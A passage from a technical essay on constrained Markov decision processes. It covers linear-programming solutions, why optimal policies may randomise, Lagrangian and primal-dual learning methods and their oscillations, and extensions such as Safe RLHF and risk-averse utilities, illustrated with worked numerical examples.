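The first line of constraints balances flows. Every visit to a state either begins the run or follows an earlier step, and γ accounts for the extra step of discounting in the second case. The main reward and the costs enter linearly because expected totals are linear in the occupancy measure. Once the solver has found x, normalising it as before gives the policy, in which each action's probability is its share of the state's total occupancy. The agent never reaches a state with total occupancy 0, so the policy can choose any action there.

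The delivery robot with the wearing battery is a small example. It starts on its round, γ is 1/2, and the limit on discounted "continue" steps is 1. C, K and W are the occupancies of continuing, parking and waiting while parked. The balance equations are C + K = 1 + C/2 and W = (K + W)/2, so W = K. The program maximises C + K/2 + W/2 subject to C ≤ 1. The solution is C = 1 and K = W = 1/2, with a return of 3/2. Normalising shows that the robot continues with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, the same policy found earlier by comparing policies directly.

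The program searches only for a stationary policy, and this loses nothing. The proof has three steps.

1. Take any policy, however much it remembers, and let x be its occupancy measure. It satisfies the balance equations, because the chance of moving to s depends only on the last state and action.
2. Normalise x to get a stationary policy π. Putting π back into the balance equations leaves one unknown for each state, its total occupancy.
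3. Those equations have exactly one solution, since γ is below 1. The occupancies of the original policy solve them, and so do the occupancies of π. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure, and with it the same expected return and the same expected costs.

The same argument shows that every non-negative solution of the balance equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, so an agent can produce any solution the solver returns.

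The proof relies on a single discount factor, because a policy's occupancy measure depends on it. If the reward and the costs have different discount factors, the best policy may not be stationary. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* shows that there is then an optimal policy that may randomise and change from step to step at first, but later becomes deterministic and stationary.

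The linear program stays small when the objective and the limits share a discount factor. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are already too many deterministic policies to list, but the program has 80 unknowns, 20 balance equations and one inequality per limit. If no policy meets all the limits, the solver reports that the program is infeasible, so the designer learns that the requirements conflict before building anything.

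### An example in which the best policy randomises

Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left the agent can stay or move right, and on the right it can only stay. The main reward is 0 for staying on the left and 1 otherwise. A second reward is 0 for staying on the left, −1 for moving and 1 for staying on the right, and its expected total must be at least 0. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

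Let runs start on the left with probability 0.8, and let p be the agent's probability of staying there. The two expected totals are

main reward: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2

second reward: −0.8(1 − p) + 0.2.

The second total is at least 0 when p is at least 0.75. The main total falls as p rises, so the best choice is p = 0.75, which earns 0.4. Of the two deterministic policies, always moving earns 1 but breaks the limit, with a second total of −0.6. Always staying meets the limit but earns only 0.2, half as much as the randomised policy.

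Runs that start on the right contribute 0.2 to the second total, and this surplus allows a move in a quarter of the runs that start on the left. If fewer runs start on the right, the surplus is smaller and allows fewer moves.

| Probability of starting left | Best probability of staying | Main reward | Main reward of the best deterministic policy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
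| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 3/4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary MDP always has one policy that is best for every starting distribution. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls this policy uniformly optimal. The table shows that a constrained MDP may have no such policy, so a wrong estimate of the starting distribution can make the chosen policy unsafe as well as inefficient. A designer who expects 60 per cent of runs to start on the left picks p = 1/3. If the true share is 80 per cent, the second total is about −0.33.

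Solving the problem separately for each starting state doesn't avoid this problem. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, show that even if the combination of costs chosen for each starting state is achievable on its own, there may be no single policy that achieves them all. For example, two starting states may lead to the same later state, where a policy that looks only at the current state and the time can't act differently depending on where the run started.

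### Why no fixed price works

Maximizing a weighted sum of the two rewards can fail to solve the constrained problem. The combined reward is r₀ + λr₁, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the second, and the weight λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. In the two-state example, the combined reward is 0 for staying in the left state and 1 − λ for moving. The agent always moves and breaks the limit if λ is below 1, and always stays and earns half of what it could if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, both actions in the left state earn 0, so every policy has the same combined return of 0.4, including those that break the limit.

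The multiplier of 1 is the rate at which the main reward would improve if the designer relaxed the limit. For example, if the second total could fall to −0.1, the agent could move with probability 0.375 and earn 0.5, a gain of 0.1 for a relaxation of 0.1. A standard solver returns the multipliers along with the occupancies. The designer can use the multipliers to see which limits hold down the main reward, but not to identify the policy.

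Szepesvári compares a constrained MDP to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob will pick each move with equal probability, all her strategies have the same expected winnings. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. Only the uniform strategy leaves him nothing to exploit. The multiplier plays Bob's role. If it is fixed at 1, always moving is as good for the agent as p = 0.75. But always moving breaks the limit, and if the multiplier can rise in response, only p = 0.75 is optimal.

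This rules out a Markov reward on the same states and actions whose only optimal policy is the randomised one. As with the delivery robot, the actions that this policy mixes would have to tie, so every other mixture of them would also be optimal. The reward with λ = 1 still makes p = 0.75 optimal, though not uniquely. A designer could also add a third action that means "stay with probability 0.75" and reward only that, but would have to solve the problem first to find that probability.

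A fixed penalty also works whenever the limit on a non-negative cost is 0 and some policy can meet it, as with a forbidden state. As with lexicographic objectives, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough penalty outweighs whatever any of them could gain by incurring the cost. The optimal policies are then exactly the best of those that avoid the cost. A designer can therefore use an ordinary reward to find the best policy under an absolute prohibition, but often can't when the limit allows some of the cost.

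Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints if it is read as a claim about which objectives a single reward can express. He still thinks it is good advice to concentrate on single-objective problems, because the methods that solve them remain useful inside algorithms that repeatedly adjust the Lagrange multiplier.

### Which policies limits can separate

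The example concerns a single best policy. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura asks more generally when limits on expected returns can admit every policy on a given list of acceptable ones and none on a list of unacceptable ones.

Several limits can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of acceptable ones. Each unacceptable policy's occupancy measure then lies outside the convex hull of the acceptable ones, where one limit can exclude it, so the designer needs at most one limit per unacceptable policy. A single limit is enough only under the stricter condition that no mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of unacceptable ones. Making the acceptable policies optimal under one reward is even harder.

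The delivery robot illustrates the difference because all its occupancy measures lie on one line. Each row of the table marks some values of p, the probability of continuing, as acceptable and others as unacceptable.

| Acceptable | Unacceptable | Several limits | One limit | Optimal under one reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 and 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 and 2/3 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2/3 | 0 and 1 | Yes | No | No |
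| 0 and 1 | 2/3 | No | No | No |

In the second row, a limit of 1 on "continue" steps separates the policies. A reward cannot separate them, because p = 2/3 can be optimal only if every value of p is optimal. In the last row, limits also fail, because any limits that admit both ends of a line also admit the points between them.

According to Skalse and Abate, the result shows that constrained MDPs are strictly more expressive than Markov rewards for tasks of this kind. The optimal policies for any Markov reward are also the policies that meet a limit set at the highest possible return, but the middle rows show that some sets defined by limits are not the optimal set for any Markov reward. Miura considers only which policies meet the limits, not the main reward, so a designer can't use the result to determine whether a constrained MDP will rank the acceptable policies correctly.

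### How much randomisation is necessary

With n limits, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most n states, a result that Szepesvári credits to Altman's book. This is because a solvable linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero unknowns than it has equations and limits, here the number of states plus n. Each state that the agent reaches needs one non-zero unknown for the action taken there, which leaves at most n for additional actions. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same counting argument for a risk-sensitive problem and finds that randomising in one state is enough. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) extends the bound to problems with infinitely many states.

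Suppose a clinic sees two conditions equally often and may spend an average of 1 per patient. Treating condition A brings a benefit of 6 at a cost of 1, and treating condition B brings a benefit of 8 at a cost of 2. The best policy treats everyone with A, which has more benefit per unit of cost, and a random half of those with B. This spends exactly 1 per patient and gives an average benefit of 5. The multiplier on the budget is 4, the benefit per unit of cost for B, so treating B has a net value of 8 − 4 × 2 = 0, the same as not treating it. With fifty conditions and one budget, the clinic would still need to randomise for at most one of them.

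The agent can randomise at every visit to a state, or it can draw one deterministic policy at the start and follow it throughout. Wei and colleagues call the second option an external mixture and note that, with one constraint, a mixture of two deterministic policies is enough. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves that, in continuous time, a mixture of N + 1 deterministic policies is enough for N constraints.

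A third option is to let the policy depend on time. The delivery robot can continue on the first step and park on the second, with no randomness. This policy has the same occupancy measure as the other two, so all three have an expected return of 3/2 and an expected battery use of 1, although individual runs look very different.

| Policy | Battery use in a run | Share of runs above 1 |
|---|---|---|
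| Continue once, then park | Always 1 | 0% |
| Continue with probability 2/3 at every step | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on | 44% |
| Toss a coin at the start, then always continue or park at once | 0 or 2 | 50% |

A constrained MDP with a limit on an expected value treats these policies as equally good, but most owners would prefer the first. If they also want to cap the share of runs above 1, they need to limit a probability as well as an expected value.

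A counter can't always replace randomisation. In the two-state example only one decision matters, so the policy can't mix actions over time instead. A stationary policy that randomises may have to do so every time it returns to the same state. But *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* shows that some optimal policy becomes deterministic and stationary after a certain step, and that before then, randomisation adds at most as many actions in total as there are constraints.

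How often the agent draws also matters. If the clinic draws separately for each patient with B, its spending over a year will be close to 1 per patient. If it draws once a year between treating everyone and treating only patients with A, it spends 1.5 per patient in some years and 0.5 in others. Both methods satisfy the limit in expectation, but a finance director would accept only the first.

### The objection to randomising, and its price

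Many users won't accept a randomised policy. Szepesvári describes a website that chooses what each customer sees by rolling a die. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers make the decisions reproducible, but no easier to explain or take responsibility for. Grand-Clément makes a similar point about treating patients, where randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

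The objection is strongest when a random choice puts someone at risk for no reason that applies to them, as in the car example. It is weaker when the agent is sharing out something scarce. A lottery for condition B may be easier to defend than the clinic's best deterministic policy within the budget, which treats everyone with B and nobody with A. That policy lowers the average benefit from 5 to 4 and leaves patients with A without the treatment that does the most good for its cost.

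In the two-state example, ruling out randomisation can reduce the reward by almost the largest amount possible. If runs start on the left 51 per cent of the time, the best randomised policy earns 0.98, while the best deterministic policy within the limit earns 0.49, the lowest reward any policy can earn, even one that ignores the limit.

Deterministic policies are also harder to find. Eugene Feinberg's 2000 paper *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proved that finding an optimal deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard, as is finding one that merely meets the limits. The proof uses the problem of finding a tour of a network that visits each of N points exactly once and ends back at the start. The points become states, the links become actions, and the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves the start. A deterministic policy that gets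 back to the start after exactly N steps has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ^N). It must have visited every point, because visiting any other point twice would trap it in a loop that never reaches the start. A deterministic policy can therefore satisfy an upper and a lower limit that together fix the return at that value only if a tour exists. Randomised policies avoid this difficulty because they can reach the same average by mixing shorter and longer loops.

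This proof needs two limits. With one limit, a designer can check whether any deterministic policy is feasible by minimising the cost as in an ordinary MDP. Finding the best such policy is still hard. In the clinic example with many conditions, choosing which to treat in full under a budget is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, which is NP-hard. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) also uses the knapsack problem to prove hardness, for plans that must keep another party willing to take part.

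NP-hardness concerns exact solutions in the worst case, but a designer may accept a near-optimal policy. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* proves that polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the best deterministic policy under limits on expected cost, which settles a question that had been open for nearly 25 years.

Another way to avoid randomisation is to tighten the requirement. Randomising helps because runs that stay well under the limit can offset runs that exceed it. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) prevents this by requiring the limit to hold after every history the agent can reach. Suppose an optimal policy randomises between two actions at some point. The two actions lead to different histories, so each must respect the limit on its own, and the agent can take the better one. At least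 one optimal policy is therefore deterministic, although it may need to depend on the history. In the two-state example, if the limit must hold for runs that start on the left as well as on average, the agent's only choice is to always stay.

The linear program also doesn't cover limits that apply from particular states onward, because each of those states has its own occupancy measure and the same policy has to generate all of them. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that under such limits, computing even a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, whether the policy is deterministic or randomised, and even if it may exceed the limits by a small fixed amount.

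## Learning a constrained policy when the model is unknown

The linear program requires a known transition function and a short list of states, and a robot that sees through a camera has neither. The robot has to learn from trial runs, usually by adjusting a neural network that picks its actions. Most methods for doing this under constraints adjust a Lagrange multiplier at the same time, so the agent learns how heavily to penalise breaking a limit while it learns how to act.

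### The primal-dual procedure

The method is called primal-dual because, in optimisation terms, the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable. Given a main reward r₀, a cost c and a limit d on the expected total cost, the agent repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy for a while and estimate its expected return and expected total cost.
2. Form the weighted reward r₀ − λc, where λ is the current multiplier.
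3. Improve the policy on this weighted reward with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Add to λ a step size times (estimated cost − d). If the result is negative, set λ to 0.

The multiplier rises when the policy breaks the limit and falls when the policy stays within it. Each additional limit gets its own multiplier. The method doesn't require the transition function, and step 3 is an ordinary single-reward problem, so a team can add constraints to its existing software.

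As in the earlier two-state example, no fixed multiplier singles out a randomised policy. A moving multiplier gets around this, but it may never stop moving, and the policy may never stop moving with it. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with one state and two actions. Imagine a robot that decides on each step whether to check a sensor. A check uses one unit of energy, and the robot has to check on at least half its steps on average. If x is the probability of checking, the task is to minimise x subject to x ≥ 0.5. The Lagrangian, which adds the priced shortfall to the energy use, is

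x + λ(0.5 − x) = (1 − λ)x + 0.5λ.

When λ is below 1, the robot does best by never checking, and when λ is above 1, it does best by always checking. At λ = 1, all values of x tie, including the correct value, 0.5.

Suppose the policy is fully re-optimized for each new multiplier λ, and λ then changes by 0.2 × (0.5 − x). At λ = 0.95 the robot never checks, so λ rises to 1.05. The robot then always checks, so λ falls back to 0.95 and the cycle repeats. Smaller steps keep λ closer to 1, but x still jumps between 0 and 1.

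Moving the policy gradually doesn't fix this either. If both variables follow their gradients at the same speed, x rises at the rate λ − 1 and λ rises at the rate 0.5 − x, so the pair circles the solution (0.5, 1) forever. With steps of size η, each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), so the pair spirals outward until x hits 0 or 1.

### How fast should the multiplier move?

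Szepesvári argues that the multiplier should move much faster than the policy. If the robot checks too rarely, the multiplier quickly becomes large, and if it checks too often, the multiplier quickly falls to zero, so x drifts towards 0.5 from either side. In his simulation, the step sizes at update k are 1/k for x and 1/√k for λ, and the policy settles at 0.5 while the multiplier keeps oscillating. With the step sizes swapped, the multiplier settles at 1 and the policy swings between its extremes.

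If the policy moves at speed a and the multiplier at speed b, the circle becomes an ellipse on which x swings √(a/b) times as widely as λ. When the multiplier moves 100 times as fast as the policy, for example, the policy swings a tenth as widely as the multiplier. Some swing remains at any fixed ratio, so the step sizes have to make a/b shrink towards zero.

Szepesvári notes with some surprise that nearly every earlier paper on two-speed learning in constrained MDPs updates the multiplier slowly and the policy quickly. His examples include Vivek Borkar's 2005 algorithm and *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2019), which uses neural networks. He suggests that a slow multiplier is popular because it simplifies the analysis and lets any existing algorithm for ordinary MDPs update the policy. But he insists that a slow multiplier cannot make the policy converge when the best policy has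 to randomise.

His own proposal was unfinished. The theorem that motivates it requires the best multiplier for each policy to be positive and finite, but in the sensor example that multiplier is 0 or infinite for every x except 0.5. He lists a full proof as an open problem and finds the slow, oscillating convergence worrying in such a simple example.

Later results qualify the criticism, because they locate the trouble in the tie and not only in the speeds. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, keep the multiplier slow and add an entropy bonus, a small reward of weight τ for acting randomly. Every multiplier then has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly as the multiplier moves. For the sensor robot it is

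x = 1/(1 + e^((1−λ)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1, the robot checks with probability 0.38 at λ = 0.95 and 0.62 at λ = 1.05. The same multiplier update now roughly halves the distance to λ = 1 each time, and the probability of checking settles at 0.5. The bonus has to suit the step size. With τ = 0.01, the policy responds so sharply to changes in λ that it starts jumping again. In larger problems the bonus also shifts the solution, so a more accurate answer needs a smaller bonus and more careful steps.

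The policy and the multiplier also do not need to be updated at different speeds. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) update both at the same speed and prove that the policy itself converges for two methods. The first adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for the multiplier. The second is an "optimistic" method, in which each update uses the last gradient to predict the next, so the iterates spiral toward the solution instead of circling it.

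The table compares the bounds that some of these proofs give on the number of policy gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy helps most.

| Method | Limits covered | Growth in work when the permitted error halves |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | One | 64 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per multiplier update | Several | 32 times |
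| The same, after solving the first policy problem accurately | Several | About 11 times |
| Lu and colleagues, solving the policy problem before every multiplier update | Several | 4 times |

The optimistic method has a much better theoretical rate, but Lu and colleagues object that this rate depends on constants that may be unbounded. Both of the 2023 rates also assume that a run can start in any state with positive probability, which is false for a robot that always starts from its charging dock. Lu and colleagues drop this assumption.

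These are upper bounds, so they don't show that one method is faster than another in practice. They also limit only the number of gradients, and a learner without a model has to estimate each gradient from many trial runs. The extensions to large problems cover policies whose log-probabilities are linear in chosen features, up to normalisation, which excludes most neural networks. Lu and colleagues compare their method with a standard primal-dual one on a two-action problem much like the sensor example. Theirs converges while the standard one oscillates, but such a small problem gives little evidence of how the methods would perform on a walking robot.

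### Averaging the policies

An older remedy accepts the swings and averages over them. Start the multiplier at 0 and add up its updates. Each one adds the step size η times the current violation, and the floor at zero can only push the multiplier up, so after K updates

average violation ≤ λ/(ηK).

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average violation approaches zero as the number of updates grows. With η = 0.2 and a multiplier near 1, the sensor robot's average shortfall after 1,000 updates is at most about 0.005, even though half its policies never check.

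To use this result, the designer stores every policy and draws one at random for each run. With enough updates, the mixture's expected return comes as close to the optimum as desired, and its expected costs come as close to the limits. But Lu and colleagues object that storing the policies takes a lot of memory and that any single policy may break the limits badly. In a fleet of sensor robots, for example, half would draw a policy that never checks. For the same reason, Ding and colleagues call averaged guarantees unfavourable for safety-critical systems.

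When the last policy converges, the designer can keep it from violating the limit by training with a slightly tighter one. If the remaining error is below 0.02, a robot trained to check on at least 52 per cent of its steps will meet the 50 per cent requirement. Ding and colleagues show that this can work for both their methods.

This requires a policy that meets the limit with room to spare, and almost all the guarantees assume that one exists. Such a policy also gives the designer an upper bound on the best multiplier, which is the reward the policy gives up divided by its room to spare. Always checking the sensor wastes 0.5 units of energy and exceeds the requirement by 0.5, so the bound is 1, which in this case equals the best multiplier. If no policy meets the limit, the multiplier keeps growing, without the clear report of infeasibility that a linear program solver gives.

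### Damping the swings

The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. In the policy update, λ is replaced by λ + ρ × (current violation), where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Near the solution of the sensor problem, x now rises at the rate λ − 1 + ρ(0.5 − x), and the last term damps the oscillation. With ρ = 0, x and λ circle the solution forever, but with any positive ρ they converge to it, and at ρ = 2 they do so without oscillating.

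An ordinary Lagrange multiplier accumulates past constraint violations, and controllers that react only to accumulated error tend to overshoot. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) Lagrangian methods, which draw on control engineering, also adjust the multiplier in response to the current violation and how fast it is changing. The proportional term provides the same damping as the augmented Lagrangian. The calculation above assumes exact gradients and a single state, so with noisy estimates and a neural network, the designer still has to tune the extra terms by experiment.

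The DeepMind robotics team whose success-rate constraint came up earlier found the Lagrangian approach highly unstable, according to Szepesvári. The team normalised the multipliers and fed the limits to the neural networks as inputs, so that one network could serve many limits. This also reduced the oscillations. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, by Roy, Girgis and colleagues, also normalises the multipliers, to handle many constraints at once. Normalising stops one multiplier from growing until it outweighs everything else, but it doesn't remove the tie. In the sensor example, λ = 1 becomes equal weights of 1/2 on energy and on checking.

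Roy and colleagues also address another common failure. An agent can often meet every limit by standing still, and it then has little reason to learn the task. They therefore add a constraint on the success rate. While the agent falls short of the required rate, their method weights the main reward, which gives frequent feedback on progress, by the success constraint's multiplier. The incentive to learn the task can then grow along with the multipliers of the other constraints.

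### Trust regions

All these methods let the agent break the limit and then raise the multiplier. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, published by Joshua Achiam and colleagues in 2017, has a harder aim, which is to keep the agent within the limits throughout learning. At each update, the agent estimates how small changes to its policy would affect return and cost, then picks the change with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost stays within the limit. A trust region caps how far the new action probabilities may move from the old ones, because the estimates are reliable only near the old policy. The theory bounds how far one update can exceed the limit, and the bound tightens as the trust region shrinks. The agent recomputes the multiplier at each update, so an outdated value can't overshoot.

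The weak point is the estimate. If the agent underestimates the cost of a change, the update can break the limit while appearing to respect it. Yan (2026), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces*, builds in a check for some of this. The method is for agents that choose a mode and a continuous control together, such as a gear and a throttle setting. It first computes a target policy by multiplying each action's old probability by

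e^((Q_r − λQ_c)/η),

where Q_r and Q_c are the action's expected future reward and cost, and η here sets how strongly the target departs from the old policy. It then fits the network to the target within a trust region. If the target's estimated cost exceeds its threshold by more than a set tolerance, the agent discards it and keeps the old policy. This check relies on the same cost estimates, and the old policy may itself be over the limit.

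Agnihotri (2025) explains in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that the formula trust-region methods usually use to compare a new policy with an old one breaks down as the discount factor approaches 1, so it cannot support a limit on the long-run average cost. Agnihotri replaces it with a bound based on how quickly the starting state stops affecting the process, and develops a separate method for tasks of fixed length.

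### Giving the policy the multiplier

An agent can also keep swinging on purpose if the swings produce the right average. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a guard that must spend at least a third of its time at each of two outer posts and otherwise as much time as possible at a middle post. The guard can't stay in the middle for two steps in a row, and it has to pass through the middle to move between the outer posts. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal and gives each post a third of the time.

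At each step, the guard earns 1 at the middle post or, at an outer post, that post's multiplier. When both multipliers are below 1, the guard keeps moving in and out of the middle post. When one is above 1 and higher than the other, the guard stays at that post permanently. None of these policies meets the requirements. When both multipliers equal 1, every policy is optimal.

The remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. In training, the agent sees many combinations of state and multipliers and learns the best action for each, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

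1. Start with all multipliers at 0.
2. Act for a fixed number of steps with the policy for the current multipliers.
3. Raise the multiplier of each requirement that fell short and lower the others, then go back to step 2.

The multipliers now serve as memory. Apart from the floor at zero, each one is proportional to the guard's shortfall in required time at a post, and when the shortfall grows large enough, the guard goes to that post.

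Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average of every required reward meets its target with probability 1. They also prove that the gap between the expected long-run main reward and the optimum is at most proportional to the multiplier's step size. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that each batch of steps gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run rewards. A variant relaxes the last assumption if the batches are long enough.

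This partly justifies using a slow multiplier, since the agent satisfies the constraints even though its policy never converges. But the multiplier has to keep being updated after training, and the constraints are guaranteed to hold only over the long run. That guarantee is of little use to a doctor who treats a patient once, unless the multiplier carries over to the next patient.

They also mention averaging the policies that appear along the way, and say that drawing actions from the average gives the same long-run behaviour. This works if the designer averages occupancy measures or mixes whole policies, but averaging action probabilities can give different behaviour. Suppose the guard shuttles two thirds of the time and spends a sixth of the time under each of the "stay" policies. Ignoring the brief moves between posts, each post gets a third of the time, as required. If the designer instead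 averages the action probabilities at each post, the guard stays at an outer post with probability only 1/6. It then spends 3/11 (about 27 per cent) of its time at each outer post and misses both targets.

In a larger test, a simulated agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. After a million training iterations, it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The requirements add up to only half the agent's time. The agent also had no main reward to maximise, so the test shows that the method can meet such requirements, but not how much reward it gives up to do so.

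The three-post guard experiment also included a primal-dual method that keeps training a single policy. One multiplier passed 1 at about update 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about update 390,000, because the agent had to relearn what to do. A policy that takes the multiplier as an input switches at once. The two runs used very different step sizes, so the length of the delay does not fairly measure the difference between the methods.

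*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running record of the constraint to the state and changes the reward by a bounded amount as the record improves or worsens. These changes make it possible to prove bounds on both the lost reward and the constraint violation during learning. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues instead gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent breaks the constraint, because it is meant to satisfy the constraint in every run.

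### A game in which the reward keeps changing

The multiplier is one case of a more general method. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) consider any problem in which the agent minimises a convex function f of its occupancy measure. Convex means that the value of f for a mixture of occupancy measures is never higher than the weighted average of its values for the measures in the mixture. Examples include constrained MDPs, matching an expert's occupancy measure, and visiting all states as evenly as possible.

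A convex function, with a mild continuity condition, is the highest of a family of linear functions:

f(x) = max over λ of [λ·x − f\*(λ)].

Here x is the occupancy measure, λ assigns a cost to each state and action, and f\* is a correction called the Fenchel conjugate. For a fixed λ, minimising the bracket is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward −λ. The problem is therefore a game in which a cost player repeatedly chooses λ to maximise the bracket and the agent repeatedly chooses a policy to minimise it. In the simplest version, the reward in each round is minus the gradient of f at the average occupancy measure so far.

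The relief agency from the earlier example, which ranks policies by the smaller of two villages' expected shares, fits this form. The reward changes each round so that it always rewards a delivery to the village that has received less so far. The agency therefore alternates between sending the lorry east and west, and the average policy gives each village half.

Zahavy and colleagues use a theorem that bounds the error by the two players' regrets. A player's regret is how much worse it has done per round than the best fixed choice in hindsight. The objective value of the average occupancy measure differs from the optimum by at most the sum of the two regrets. With suitable algorithms, the error shrinks like 1/√K after K rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. This doesn't count the runs needed to estimate the occupancy measure. A learner that uses fresh data for each estimate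 needs about eight times as many runs to halve the error, and they conjecture that reusing old data would reduce this to four.

The paper supports Szepesvári's reading of the reward hypothesis as research advice, since anyone with a good algorithm for maximising rewards can use it on a much larger class of objectives. But its results contradict the claim that one reward function is enough to state the objective. The paper proves that for some convex f no fixed reward has the same optimal policies, because f may have no deterministic optimum. Its method instead uses a reward that depends on everything the agent has done in earlier rounds, and the designer has to supply f to compute it.

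The method also handles only objectives that are functions of the occupancy measure. In the problem with two payments and a coin, three policies had the same occupancy measure but different risks, so no function f can distinguish them. If f is not convex, the game still gives lower and upper bounds on the best achievable value, but it may not give a solution.

### Violations in training and in the final policy

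A primal-dual learner that starts with a multiplier of 0 will usually break the limit at first. The sensor robot begins by never checking. With a step size of 0.2, its multiplier rises by 0.1 per update, so it takes ten updates to reach 1, and the robot breaks the requirement throughout. Violations during training matter a great deal on a real road, though not in a simulator, and evaluating only the final policy misses them.

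Researchers who use Safety Gym, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2019, are meant to report both the cost per episode and the average cost over the whole of training. Its simulated robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes while hazards around them add to the cost. In the original comparison, standard algorithms with a simple Lagrange multiplier kept to the limits better than *Constrained Policy Optimization*, even though only the latter has a guarantee for every update. This reversed earlier findings, and OpenAI's researchers attributed it to approximation errors in the method's updates.

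More recent comparisons favour trust regions again. Agnihotri reports that Lagrangian and penalty methods often oscillate or satisfy constraints only weakly, and that the new trust-region methods beat earlier ones. The experiments plot reward and cost throughout training, averaged over five runs, which is enough to show a typical learning curve but few for judging how often a method fails badly. One experiment sets limits of 10 and 25 on two costs and tests what happens when the method accounts for only one of the costs. Yan compares methods on four simulated tasks with three cost limits each, gives all of them the same number of interactions, and reports a favourable balance of reward and cost. Giving each method the same number of interactions makes the comparison fairer, but the methods can still differ in how many of those interactions break the limit. Agnihotri and Yan were each evaluating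 a method they had proposed.

An agent that must stay within its constraints even while learning needs some prior knowledge. Szepesvári describes an algorithm by Zheng and Ratliff that satisfies its constraints at every step with high probability, but it assumes known transitions and a safe starting policy. The algorithm's total loss of reward grows as T^(3/4) over T steps, so halving the average loss per step takes 16 times as long. Another approach uses a safety filter that changes any dangerous action before it takes effect. The agent can then learn with an ordinary reward, and the difficult part becomes designing the filter.

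Language model developers use the same methods. Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023, trains one model to predict how helpful people will find an answer and another to predict how harmful they will find it. It then maximises predicted helpfulness under a limit on predicted harm, using a multiplier that adjusts during training. Agnihotri's more recent method, MOPO, maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds, and replaces gradient steps with closed-form updates. Agnihotri tests it on an assistant task and on summarising Reddit posts, and reports that it scales to models with billions of parameters. In both methods, the constraint applies to a model's prediction of human judgement, averaged over many prompts. A language model can therefore stay within the limit and still give some very harmful answers, either because the prediction is wrong or because harmless answers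 to other prompts lower the average harm.

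## Penalising variance and using risk-averse utilities

A limit on an average allows single runs to go badly. To guard against bad runs, an objective has to account for how much the return varies. Designers usually either apply a utility function f to the return G of each run and maximise the expected utility, E[f(G)], or maximise the expected return minus a multiple of its variance. The variance is the average squared distance between the return and its mean.

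A utility function is risk-averse if it is concave, meaning that each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before. With f(G) = √G, the certain $900,000 from the earlier example has a utility of about 949, while the even chance of $2,000,000 has an expected utility of about 707, so the agent takes the certain sum. A large enough variance penalty leads to the same choice. Over several steps, however, a variance penalty can make an agent turn down a free reward, which an agent with an increasing utility function never does.

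### Why a Markov reward cannot hold a curved utility

When each run contains a single payment, the designer can reward a payment of x with √x instead of x. This doesn't work when a run contains several payments that add up. Under square-root utility, a first payment of 1 adds 1 to the agent's utility and a second adds only about 0.41, but a Markov reward has to be the same for the same action in the same state, whatever the agent has already earned.

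Skalse and Abate prove that no cleverer reward gets around this. Their Theorem 2 takes two Markov rewards, R₁ and R₂, with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, where γ is at least 0.5. Suppose that their returns, G₁ and G₂, rank all infinite sequences of state–action pairs in the same order. Then

G₁ = bG₂ + a

for some number a and some positive number b. A risk-averse utility keeps the order of the trajectories, since more is still better, but changes the distances between them. The theorem says that a Markov reward cannot change those distances except by rescaling them all.

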